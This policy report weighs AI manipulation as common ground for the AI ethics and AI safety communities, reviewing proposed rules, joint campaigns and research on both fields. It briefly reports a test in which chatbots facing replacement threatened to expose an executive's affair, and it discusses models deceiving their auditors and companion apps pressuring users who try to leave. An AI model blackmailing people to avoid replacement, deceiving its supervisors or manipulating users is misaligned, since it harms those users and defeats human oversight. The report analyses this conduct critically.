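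A duty to disclose and test looks more workable. A developer would have to tell a regulator what it rewarded, including session length and user ratings, and compare the model's behaviour before and after training. It would have to test separately for effects on users who seem lonely, very young or unwell, because an average can hide harm to a small group. Companies would object that their training methods are trade secrets, which justifies keeping the disclosures confidential but not exempting companies from making them. Companies could also disguise an objective by calling it "user satisfaction", which sounds harmless but may reward much the same behaviour as "time spent".

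I think the two communities could most easily agree on this measure, since both have reasons to want to know what companies reward. It would also give safety researchers evidence about a model before release, which a ban on pleading messages would not. Its main weakness is that it reaches only developers who keep records and obey regulators.

### Keeping human weaknesses out of the data

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025) to ban certain data from training sets so that models do not learn about human weaknesses. This would limit capability, and the proposal comes from someone outside AI safety. It is appealing because a system cannot exploit a weakness it has not learned about.

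Skladany opens with a test in which chatbots read an executive's emails, learned that they were about to be replaced, and often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. Under this report's definitions, this is coercion more than manipulation, but it also shows how little special knowledge a model needs, since it can learn from almost any novel or newspaper that people fear exposure. Removing everything that reveals human weakness from the training data would remove most of what people have written about each other, and the resulting model would be worse at comforting someone or warning them about a scam.

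The experiments also give the proposal little support. In political arguments, models persuaded mainly by making many claims, and personal information about the listener added less than half a point. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned whom to exploit from users' feedback, so cleaning the original data might not have stopped it. Emotional manipulation by AI companions could depend more on such knowledge, but these studies did not test this.

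A narrower rule has better prospects. Lawmakers could forbid companies to train models on what users confide about their grief, health or loneliness unless the users separately agree. Ethics researchers who worry about surveillance would have reason to support this, and safety researchers might value it because it would deprive models of practice on vulnerable people. Companies would lose some useful data, including examples of how to respond well to someone in distress.

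### Making developers pay

Both sides of the dispute over the pause letter wanted developers to be held accountable for the harm they cause. Liability is attractive because legislators need not predict which technique will be harmful or which level of ability is dangerous, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find out itself.

Liability deters a company only if it expects to pay for most of the damage. Suppose a pleading message earns a companion app $20 million a year and does $30,000 of harm to each of 1,000 users, or $30 million in all. If one victim in ten sues and wins, the company pays $3 million and keeps the message. Damages would have to be about seven times the actual harm before dropping the message became cheaper. The problem is worse than usual with manipulation because many victims never learn that they were manipulated. Multiplied damages or fines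 can correct for this, as can access to training records, which would help victims who sue prove their cases.

Liability is much weaker for harms that are very small for each person or catastrophic. If a chatbot shifts a voter's view by two points, a court could not put a figure on the voter's loss, so a public authority would have to act instead. A company that helped cause a catastrophe could not pay for the damage, and it knows in advance that it can lose no more than its total assets. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, since insurers have a reason to inspect a model before covering it, but no insurer could cover the loss of human control.

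A safety researcher could accept liability as one part of a law, but probably not as a substitute for tests before release. Many ethics researchers could accept such tests in return if developers ran them on ordinary products and vulnerable users as well as on imagined catastrophes. The two groups would find it much harder to agree on two other proposals. A fixed ceiling on persuasive ability would sacrifice teaching and health advice to prevent a danger that many ethics researchers doubt, and a law confined to consumer products would not cover a model talking to its own auditors.

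## Have the two communities campaigned together against manipulation?

Organisations from both communities have campaigned together at least once with manipulation as the main complaint. In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked a US regulator to investigate the companion app Replika. Larger joint statements have named manipulation as one danger among many. The campaigns that produced laws were about children. Parents and child-safety groups did most of the visible work in those campaigns.

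### The complaint against Replika

The Tech Justice Law Project, the Young People's Alliance and Encode filed a complaint about the AI companion app Replika with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive and unfair business practices. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) calls all three "tech ethics organizations", but Encode belongs at least as much to the safety community. It began in 2020 as a student campaign against risk-scoring algorithms in Californian bail decisions, and in 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks.

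The complaint concerned both advertising and design. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), Replika's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits that nobody had clinically validated and quoted users who did not exist. The groups also alleged that clicking on a blurred "romantic" image from a Replika companion brought up an offer to buy the premium version, and that companions suggested upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments.

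Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, told Chow that the companions were built "to manipulate people into spending more time online". Encode called Replika "a manipulative platform". The three groups alleged mental, financial and social harm to current users, so Encode could join without asking its partners to believe anything about future AI systems. This is probably the clearest example so far of the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind.

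The complaint about Replika has had little visible effect. The FTC has announced no action against Replika or its maker, Luka. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect young people, which the Tech Justice Law Project welcomed, but the inquiry covered seven larger AI companies and not Luka. By then the families of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine had sued over the teenagers' deaths, and those lawsuits are more likely to have prompted the inquiry than a complaint about a different company.

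A second complaint, in June 2025, had more signatories but no obvious partner from the AI safety community. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) requested an investigation of chatbots that pose as therapists. The 22 organisations behind it included the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry's power, along with unions, disability groups and two of the three Replika complainants. Encode is not on the list, but it may simply not have been asked.

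### The chatbot laws in New York and California

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, helped to develop the state's law on unsafe chatbot features, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, reported that more than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners had endorsed the bill by the time the legislature passed it unanimously.

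Parents supplied much of the pressure. Common Sense Media brought dozens of them, along with partner groups, to the state capital for two days of lobbying. It credited thousands more with contacting their representatives, and thanked Maria Raine for speaking publicly about the death of her son, Adam.

No AI safety organisation appears prominently in this record. The Tech Oversight Project's announcement names only itself and the Kids Code Coalition among the supporters, so some of the others may have come from the safety community. The clearest link between the two communities is Alex Bores, who sponsored the chatbot bill in the state Assembly and had earlier sponsored the RAISE Act on catastrophic risks. He took up the concerns of both communities, but this did not require them to form an alliance.

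California's SB 1119 followed a similar course. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, and a picture in Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother, Maria Raine, holding a photograph of him at the signing. The one large difference was that OpenAI, the company the Raines are suing, supported the law. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, quotes the company's view that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

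The New York campaigners would have been wary of that endorsement. The Tech Oversight Project praised their bill because the industry had not written it, and complained that "Big Tech killed or gutted" similar bills elsewhere. OpenAI's attitude may have been different in California because the law there gives a company more room to defend itself.

### Two declarations with long lists

More than 200 prominent people launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit. The text warns of "large-scale manipulation of individuals including children", as well as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations.

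The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which work on AI safety and governance, manage the campaign, and many of its signatories come from the safety community, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety. But Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now who has written about the labour and natural resources that AI consumes, also signed. So did Beeban Kidron, who founded the children's rights group 5Rights, and the Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns on privacy. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported that company employees signed too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is on the list.

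The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, which makes it easier to sign, but it does offer examples. One is a ban on deploying systems that persuade better than human experts and "are used to manipulate large populations simultaneously". This combines a capability threshold with a deployment rule, so each community gets the kind of rule it tends to prefer. A regulator would have to prove both that a system was persuasive enough and that it was used for mass manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues have already shown AI beating elite debaters, so most future disputes would be about how a system was used. Another example would forbid "hidden or manipulative interactions with minors".

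The organisers report six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries. They say the same six areas of risk, including mass manipulation and children's safety, came up independently at every workshop. "Independently" seems too strong, since people who attend a workshop on the call have presumably read it, and the call names both of those risks. The campaign reports no agreement between governments, and its deadline is the end of this month.

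The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, tried to build a wider coalition. It held a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 and published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March. Safety groups such as ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode endorsed it, as did the other two Replika complainants, along with the consumer group Public Citizen and several trade unions. Meredith Whittaker, who founded AI Now with Crawford and now runs the messaging service Signal, signed as an individual. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

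Religious bodies and parents gave this coalition much of its reach. Its supporters include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE!, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and several rabbis. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, also signed. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* describes the New Orleans meeting as a discussion of how AI might hurt humanity, "especially young people". Evangelical leaders and bereaved parents can probably get a hearing from conservative legislators who would ignore a letter from computer scientists.

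Manipulation is a small part of the text. One of the 33 principles is that AI should not cause addiction or compulsive use "through manipulation, sycophantic validation, or attachment formation". A few others are closely related, such as those against exploiting children's emotional attachment or data about users' mental states. But the document also calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. It opposes legal personhood for AI systems and government bailouts for AI companies.

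Signatories have to accept more than 30 principles at once, which is far more than an incompletely theorized agreement on a single policy would require. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support a rule against addictive chatbots, but may not want to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Few other organisations seem to have published similar reservations.

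The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). According to the declaration's website, 73 per cent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72 per cent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The margin of error for a sample this size is about three points, so protecting children from manipulation was not clearly more popular than the other two causes. The question also combined manipulation with the protection of children, so it does not measure how many people object to the manipulation of adults.

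### Who did not sign

A May 2026 copy of the declaration's list of signatories does not include Timnit Gebru, her institute DAIR or AI Now. Neither institute signed the Red Lines call. None of the three seems to have given a reason, and their absence is only weak evidence that they refused, since people miss emails and organisations have rules about what they sign.

Two groups that endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Economic Security Project, appear with DAIR on a joint statement hosted by the AI Now Institute, so DAIR does not avoid everyone who signed the declaration.

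Gebru had, however, objected to the wider debate in May 2023. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023) describes an open letter by 16 women and nonbinary experts, many from the Global South. The signatories included Gebru, Safiya Noble of the Center on Race and Digital Justice, and Nighat Dad of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. They criticised journalists for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI, citing recent coverage of Hinton as an example. They wanted the media and policymakers to seek guidance from the communities that AI harms most.

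A shared objection to manipulation would not answer the letter's complaint. The letter describes discrimination, harassment, surveillance and attempts by technology companies to silence critics, and its complaint is also about who decides which harms come first. According to *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a Future of Life Institute text from the New Orleans meeting, the institute wrote the declaration's preamble itself. An activist who objects to safety organisations setting the agenda could see an invitation to endorse the declaration as another example of this, even if the declaration condemned manipulation.

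The strongest record of cooperation between researchers is a statement on AI harms and policy that the leaders of the ethics community's FAccT conference published in June 2023. More than 250 people signed it. Besides Gebru, the signatories included Joy Buolamwini, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, all well known for research on how AI systems fail or harm particular groups. Several people who work on catastrophic risk also signed, including Andrew Critch, Roman Yampolskiy and Haydn Belfield. So did Alan Chan and David Krueger, two of the researchers who proposed the four axes of manipulation, and Zachary Kenton, who had defined manipulation from the safety side.

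The statement listed "language models exacerbating manipulation and misinformation" as one example of harm, along with biased algorithms that deny people health care. It called on policymakers to use the tools that researchers already have. VentureBeat noted at the time that it focused on current harms, unlike the pause letter and the one-sentence warning about extinction that had appeared a few weeks before. People could support it without accepting that future AI might be uncontrollable, and it proposed no specific law.

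Yampolskiy, Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI alignment researcher at MIT, signed both the FAccT statement and the Pro-Human declaration. Gebru and Buolamwini signed only the FAccT statement. This sample is small, but it fits Häggström's observation that safety researchers seldom object to ethics work itself. A safety researcher gives up very little by agreeing that biased algorithms are harmful, but an ethics researcher who endorses a ban on superintelligence lends support to a prediction that many in the ethics community think is false and distracting.

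### What held the coalitions together?

| Campaign | Place of manipulation | Safety participants | Ethics, consumer or children's advocates | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT statement, 2023 | One example of harm | Critch, Yampolskiy, Krueger and others | Gebru, Buolamwini, Raji and others | Made no specific demand |
| Replika complaint, 2025 | Central | Encode | Tech Justice Law Project, Young People's Alliance | No announced action against Replika |
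| Red Lines call, 2025 | One of several risks | Hinton, Bengio, Center for AI Safety | Crawford, Kidron, Center for Digital Democracy | Workshops, but no reported agreement |
| Pro-Human declaration, 2026 | One of 33 principles | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI | Whittaker, Public Citizen, Parents RISE! | Asked for no particular bill |
| New York chatbot law, 2026 | Central to the rules, but campaigners stressed children | No prominent organisation | Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight Project, parents | Law |
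| California's SB 1119, 2026 | Part of a broader child-safety law | No prominent organisation | The Raine family | Law |

Only the two campaigns about children changed the law, and safety organisations were least visible in those two. Six cases are too few to prove much. State legislatures run by Democrats are easier to persuade than the United Nations, so whom a campaign lobbied may explain its result as much as the issue it chose.

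The FTC offers a somewhat closer comparison. In 2024, before he became its chair, commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising, but the remark suggested he might be unsympathetic to a complaint about emotional dependence. Yet the FTC under Ferguson opened its chatbot inquiry within a year, once the subject was young people.

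Focusing on children also avoids most of the philosophical difficulty of defining manipulation. If a chatbot flatters an adult into spending every evening with it, Susser and colleagues would ask whether the influence was hidden, and Tarsney would ask whether the adult would approve on reflection. Few people think a 12-year-old's approval settles the matter, so campaigners can agree that a chatbot should stop treating a child this way without agreeing on what manipulation is.

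The drawback is that the agreement may not extend to adults. New York's restrictions lapse once users prove they are adults, so the campaign did nothing lasting for people like Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, the two plaintiffs who say ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Safety researchers gain even less, because a chatbot that never flatters a child could still deceive its auditors.

Opposition to the companies mattered too, though less consistently. The Pro-Human coalition presented itself as a response to Silicon Valley's recklessness, according to Dawn, and in New York the campaigners treated the industry as the enemy. But OpenAI supported the Californian law, and employees of the leading laboratories signed the Red Lines call. Hostility to the companies can help recruit unions and consumer groups, but it would have kept out OpenAI and the laboratory employees.

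### Free expression

Some opponents object that these campaigns would have the state decide how software may talk. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot cold to a child who needs encouragement, since nobody would sue it for withholding that encouragement.

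This objection is stronger against some campaigns than others. The Replika complainants objected to invented testimonials and to sales offers timed for moments of intimacy, and consumer law has long restricted deceptive selling. New York went further by restricting flattery and expressions of feeling whether or not the chatbot is selling anything, so its restrictions are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

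American courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in Megan Garcia's case declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage. Character.AI and Google have since settled several lawsuits over minors' use of chatbots, so no appeals court will rule on the question in those cases.

### Access to useful tools

Companion apps may help some users. WSKG (2025) reported, when New York passed its first companion law, that technology executives had promoted the apps as a social remedy. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped to give lonely users a supportive friend. Chow notes that researchers have found both benefits and signs of addiction. Rules that make companions more expensive to run, or that lead companies to turn away everyone under 18, would take those benefits from some users who were never harmed.

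The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument against a different Californian law, which restricts "addictive" features on social media for people under 16. It said the definition was so broad that the law would amount to a ban and cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". That argument could apply to chatbots if a company found it cheaper to exclude children than to redesign its product.

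In response to the claim about loneliness, Melodi Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project said that companies cannot solve it with "data-extracting and profit-seeking products". This is too sweeping, because a company can make money from something that helps people. A better reply is that companion apps can operate without manipulating users who try to leave. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, one of the six apps tested, Flourish, never used a manipulative message to keep a departing user. Campaigners can therefore oppose these messages without opposing AI companionship, although New York's ban on suggesting a relationship with a child restricts both.

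### Moral panic

Adults have worried about what comics, television and video games would do to children, often with little evidence, and a sceptic could say the worry about chatbots is no different. The sceptic could add that grieving parents are persuasive witnesses regardless of the statistics, and that about 93 per cent of the young people in Gallup's survey had a strong in-person friendship. A campaign built on a few terrible cases might then produce a law that reassures adults more than it protects children.

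Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws the opposite lesson from history. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, argues that regulators let social media companies judge their own safety until harm was widespread. Outside researchers depended on data that the companies could withdraw, and some companies did. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring its platforms.

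The argument assumes that social media did serious harm, which researchers still dispute. Belli's point about evidence is stronger. Anyone can collect public posts and study what a social network promotes, but only the user and the company see a conversation with a chatbot, so outsiders can't easily confirm or refute the charge of moral panic. Belli wants the law to define what counts as safe and public authorities to check, as under European food law. Independent audits on that model could show sceptics that the fears were exaggerated, or show campaigners how many users beyond those in the lawsuits were harmed.

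## Is manipulation better common ground than the alternatives?

Campaigners in New York and California won laws against manipulative chatbots by talking about children, and safety organisations played no prominent part. The two communities might therefore do better to unite behind some other cause. A good bridge issue should pass five tests:

1. The communities broadly agree about what is going wrong and who should answer for it.
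2. Both can support a specific policy, in enough detail for a legislator to draft it.
3. Good evidence shows that the problem is real and that the policy would reduce it.
4. The public cares about it.
5. Neither community has to drop its own priorities to take part.

The second test matters most, because without a policy there is nothing to agree on. The fifth is the easiest to fail without noticing. Roytburg and Miller describe a fear of "deferred justice", in which money and attention go to speculative future risks while people AI already harms have to wait. An issue would fail this test if it required an ethics organisation to campaign on extinction, or a safety organisation to treat the loss of human control as a fantasy.

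### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (the philosopher who proposed the accumulative hypothesis) looked for shared problems in 3,555 research papers. The 1,775 ethics papers came from FAccT and AIES, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

They drew up a list of 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety, along with similar lists of remedies. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and gave it up to three labels, first from its own field's list and then from both lists combined. Where papers from one field often fitted labels from the other, the two fields had a problem in common. The paper highlights seven:

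- systems that people cannot interpret or explain
- mistakes in specifying what a system should do or is able to do
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- inadequate governance
- missing information about training data
- systems that perform worse, or less fairly, when conditions differ from those in training
- malicious use

Manipulation is not on this list, although propagandists' use of AI would come under malicious use. The two communities also have less in common on some of the listed topics than it seems. An ethics researcher who studies explanations may want a rejected loan applicant to learn what to change, while a safety researcher may want to know what is happening inside the model. On governance, the ethics papers are mostly about who is liable, and the safety papers are about whether systems will stay reliable.

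Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by how they treat the other field. "Radical confrontation" papers try to discredit the other side, and "disengagement" papers don't address its arguments at all. "Compartmentalized coexistence" papers present both sets of concerns side by side without dealing with the tensions between them, while "critical bridging" papers address the disagreements and still build something useful to both fields. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two.

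All but 163 of the papers were disengaged. The percentages that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report imply the following split among the rest:

| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, which fits Häggström's impression of who attacks whom. The large disengaged group is less worrying than its name suggests, because most of it probably reflects ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but someone who tests a ranking algorithm for fairness without mentioning loss of control hasn't refused anything.

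The sorting is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the later figures are not an independent check.

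### How much of the research concerns manipulation?

Neither list of risks has a category called manipulation. The nearest labels are mostly rare:

| Risk label | List | Times applied |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decision-making (for comparison) | Ethics | 843 |
| Erosion of civic discourse and social justice | Ethics | 127 |
| Polarisation and echo chambers | Ethics | 19 |
| Emotional dependency and parasocial relationships | Ethics | 17 |
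| Psychosis or suicidal ideation triggered by AI | Ethics | 5 |
| Sycophancy | Safety | 5 |

Four more ethics labels are loosely related to manipulation: treating AI as human, impersonation, political misinformation, and the loss of trust between people. Adding them brings the total to 215, about a quarter of the figure for bias. This total overstates the amount of work on manipulation, since one paper can have several labels and much of the work on civic discourse is about other topics.

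Part of the gap comes from the labels, because bias has one very broad category while influence over people is split across many. An abstract may also leave out manipulation even when half the paper discusses it. Nobody checked the single annotator's choices against a second person's. The stated cut-off of 9 July 2025 is before most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, though some of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite as examples appeared in conference proceedings that October. A new count would almost certainly find more work on dependence and sycophancy.

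Manipulation does better among the 163 papers that engage with the other field. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read them in full and devised its own codes. It applied its code "AI manipulation of human autonomy" to 20 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent each for concentration of power and for independent oversight and auditing, and 5 per cent for legal liability.

This is the study's best support for manipulation as common ground, but it rests on few papers, since 20 per cent of 59 is 12 and 15 per cent is nine. Across all 163 papers, the percentages work out to about 25 each for manipulation and concentration of power, and about 40 for the transparency of AI decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check these codes against a human reading either. Researchers who try to connect the fields do write about manipulation, but there is no sign that they prefer it to the alternatives.

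Research overlap is also weak evidence of who would campaign together. About a quarter of the bridging papers discuss how to teach a model human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. But so do more than a third of the confrontational papers, some of which deny that anyone can combine contested values into a single target for a model. Two fields can therefore engage with the same topic because they disagree about it. The study also leaves out most of the people who run campaigns, since parents' groups and organisations such as PauseAI rarely publish at research conferences.

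### Transparency and independent audits

Audits come closest to drawing equal interest from the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's annotator applied the ethics label for audits 153 times and its safety counterpart 150 times. The counts are close partly because of how the labels were defined, since the safety label also covers risk assessments, which have a separate label on the ethics side. Still, no other alternative to manipulation gets this much attention from both fields.

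The strongest argument for audits is that people can support them without agreeing on what the auditor will find. Someone who expects discrimination and someone who expects sabotage both need access to the system and an inspector whom the company doesn't control. Roytburg and Miller similarly pair the fields' technical work, matching transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, and accountability with scalable oversight. Even the pause letter and the hostile reply to it took similar positions on audits.

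Audits are harder to agree on once somebody has to decide what the auditor will test, because time spent testing a hiring tool for bias can't be spent testing whether a model deceives its supervisors. Researchers in both fields also doubt that existing tests measure what they are supposed to, and a company that passes a bad test can advertise the result.

Among the papers that try to bridge the fields, public oversight, including audits and incident reports, comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers but only one of the 21 ethics papers. It also comes up in seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that ethics researchers who care about oversight may see it more as something to demand from the safety community's allies in industry than as a joint project.

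### Developer liability

Both sides of the pause dispute wanted developers to be held accountable for harm. Liability suits a coalition whose members disagree about what AI is, because a court can order a company to pay without deciding whether its chatbot had intentions. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, liability was about as popular as protecting children from manipulation.

But the ethics community shows more interest in liability than the safety community does. The ethics list has a label for gaps in liability and accountability, applied 161 times, and another for redress, applied 72 times. The safety list has no equivalent. Safety researchers may well favour liability, which the pause letter called for, without regarding it as a research subject. Both communities can easily endorse it, but the safety community would find it hard to make liability its main cause because lawsuits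 come too late for a catastrophe.

### Concentration of power

On 16 March 2023, six days before the pause letter, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum called *We are fighting a shared battle* proposed a more ambitious basis for an alliance. It argues that if AI systems are "stochastic parrots", talk of superintelligence gives a few companies cover for the harm their products do, and if superintelligence is close, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, the harm comes from a few firms that can make decisions for the rest of humanity without its consent, so the two communities can act against those firms without first agreeing on how close superintelligence is.

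Of the alternatives, concentration of power offers the best diagnosis, because it explains why the disagreement about AI's abilities need not matter. People on both sides hold versions of it. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, AI Now's executive director, Amba Kak, warned government leaders and company executives that they risked entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, 2023). On the safety side, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world in *Extreme power concentration*. The Pro-Human coalition's declaration also gives more room to power than to manipulation. Avoiding concentrated power is one of its five themes, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

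Agreement weakens when someone proposes a remedy. Kak was talking about companies that already dominate markets through data, computing power and capital. 80,000 Hours fears a future in which a tiny group chooses the goals of AI systems that run the economy and the army, and it admits to "high uncertainty" about solutions. The obvious answer to market dominance is to break up the largest companies or help their rivals. But most papers in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample that discuss competition between developers argue that it undermines safety precautions, so a safety researcher could worry that more competitors would make developers less careful.

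Open models cause an even sharper conflict. If only a few approved companies may run the most capable systems, fewer people can misuse them, but those companies become more powerful. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that safety has become a reason to let a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier, and proposes a well-funded research commons instead. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise identify the amount of central control over AI as the main disagreement in papers on openness.

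Blaming the companies also misses some cases. An anonymous person who modifies an open model at home has very little power of the kind the essay describes. And in 2026 a company resisted the state. The Next Web reported that October that Anthropic had sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the US government refused any restrictions. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls this dispute a "warning shot". Someone who aimed only to weaken AI companies would have found it hard to decide which side to support.

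Finally, some critics of concentrated power in AI count the safety community among the powerful. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces a set of academic papers on the subject, some of which examine the culture of AI safety. An alliance against concentrated power would have to decide early whether to target the wealthy donors who fund much safety work.

### Military AI

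Military AI has a longer record of cooperation than any of the other candidates. When Stix and Maas proposed it as common ground in 2021, activists, lawyers and organisations concerned with both present and future risks, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on it for years. It also comes with a simple policy, that a human must decide whether to use lethal force. A human rights lawyer can support this because a machine cannot be held accountable for a war crime, and a safety researcher can support it because it prevents systems that nobody fully controls from deciding to use weapons.

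Yet neither of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's risk lists has a military label. The closest are on the safety side, for cyberattacks (40) and for the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons (21). Few researchers in these samples seem to work on the military use of AI, and the campaign needs diplomats and former officers more than it needs experts on fairness or alignment. A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not affect hiring software, companion apps or the training of ever more capable models. The campaign is a good cause for the two communities to share, but it would not bring their everyday work much closer together.

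### How the candidates compare

| Issue | Shared diagnosis | Specific policy | Evidence | Public support | Room for both sets of priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fair | Strong for children, fair for adults | Strong for small effects, weak for large ones | Strong for children | Strong |
| Transparency and audits | Fair | Strong | Fair | Unclear | Strong |
| Developer liability | Strong | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair |
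| Concentration of power | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak |
| Military AI | Fair | Strong | Thin in both research fields | Unclear | Fair |

These scores are rough, and anyone who thinks the large AI companies are the root of the problem would score concentration of power higher. Manipulation's main advantages are that the public can picture its victims and that experiments show how it happens. Audits and liability offer better policies, but they are remedies and manipulation is a problem, so a campaign can use public concern about manipulation to win the audits and liability that both communities want.

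### A policy to sign and a slogan to avoid

A narrow policy that both communities could sign might read like this:

> A company whose chatbot has more than one million monthly users must meet four requirements before it releases a new model, and once a year afterwards. It must give the regulator a confidential account of what it rewarded in training, including user ratings and time spent. It must pay for an auditor, chosen by the regulator, to measure how often the chatbot pressures users who say they are leaving, encourages users to harm themselves or others, and misreports its actions to its supervisors. It must publish the results, with separate figures for children and for users who appear lonely or in crisis. It must correct any behaviour that exceeds limits the regulator has set in advance, or withhold the model until it has.

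The rule does not use the word "manipulation", so nobody has to choose between Klenk's definition and Tarsney's. It holds the company responsible throughout, as "Stochastic Parrots" asked, and the separate figures stop the company from hiding a small group of victims in an average. Safety researchers get information about training before release and a test for whether the model deceives its supervisors. Neither community has to endorse a claim about whether AI has intentions or might cause human extinction. Both give something up, since the rule does not cover small companion apps or powerful models that companies keep for their own use.

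A slogan such as "Stop AI from manipulating humanity" would work better on a banner, and most people in both communities object to what it describes. But it blames AI without mentioning the company, a way of talking that Bender and Gebru consider deceptive. "Humanity" is also too general to draw attention to the lonely teenager whom an ethics organisation wants people to notice. Worst of all, the slogan doesn't specify a policy, so one signatory could use it to demand a ban on pleading messages while another used it to demand a halt to training.

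*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) helps to explain why people who sincerely support the slogan could still lobby for different laws. People who see intelligence as one general capacity tend to want rules on what models can do, whatever their application, while those who think intelligence depends on context tend to want rules that vary by setting, with more public participation.

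Something similar has already happened to the word "safety". Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the word covered discrimination, independent audits and limits on the use of data. Two years later, California's best-known "AI safety" bill was about catastrophes. The proposed pause in AI development is another warning. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for it as evidence that the two communities share a critique of AI, but the proposal set off the communities' most public quarrel.

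### Where the agreement could break down

Stix and Maas thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on vague principles. They contrasted a promise that developers will act responsibly, which commits nobody to anything, with a workable certification scheme that names its safety tests. A vague agreement is worse than none in one respect, because the partners stop arguing about their differences without getting a policy.

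The chatbot policy avoids that problem but could still break down later. Suppose an auditor finds that a new model almost never pressures anyone or lies to its supervisors, but can change the minds of most experts who talk to it. A safety organisation might want to delay its release. An ethics organisation could reply that the model had passed the audit, and that nobody had agreed to limit persuasion as such. Or suppose the auditor asks to read millions of private conversations to find users in crisis. The safety organisation might accept this as necessary to get good data, while the ethics organisation might consider it surveillance.

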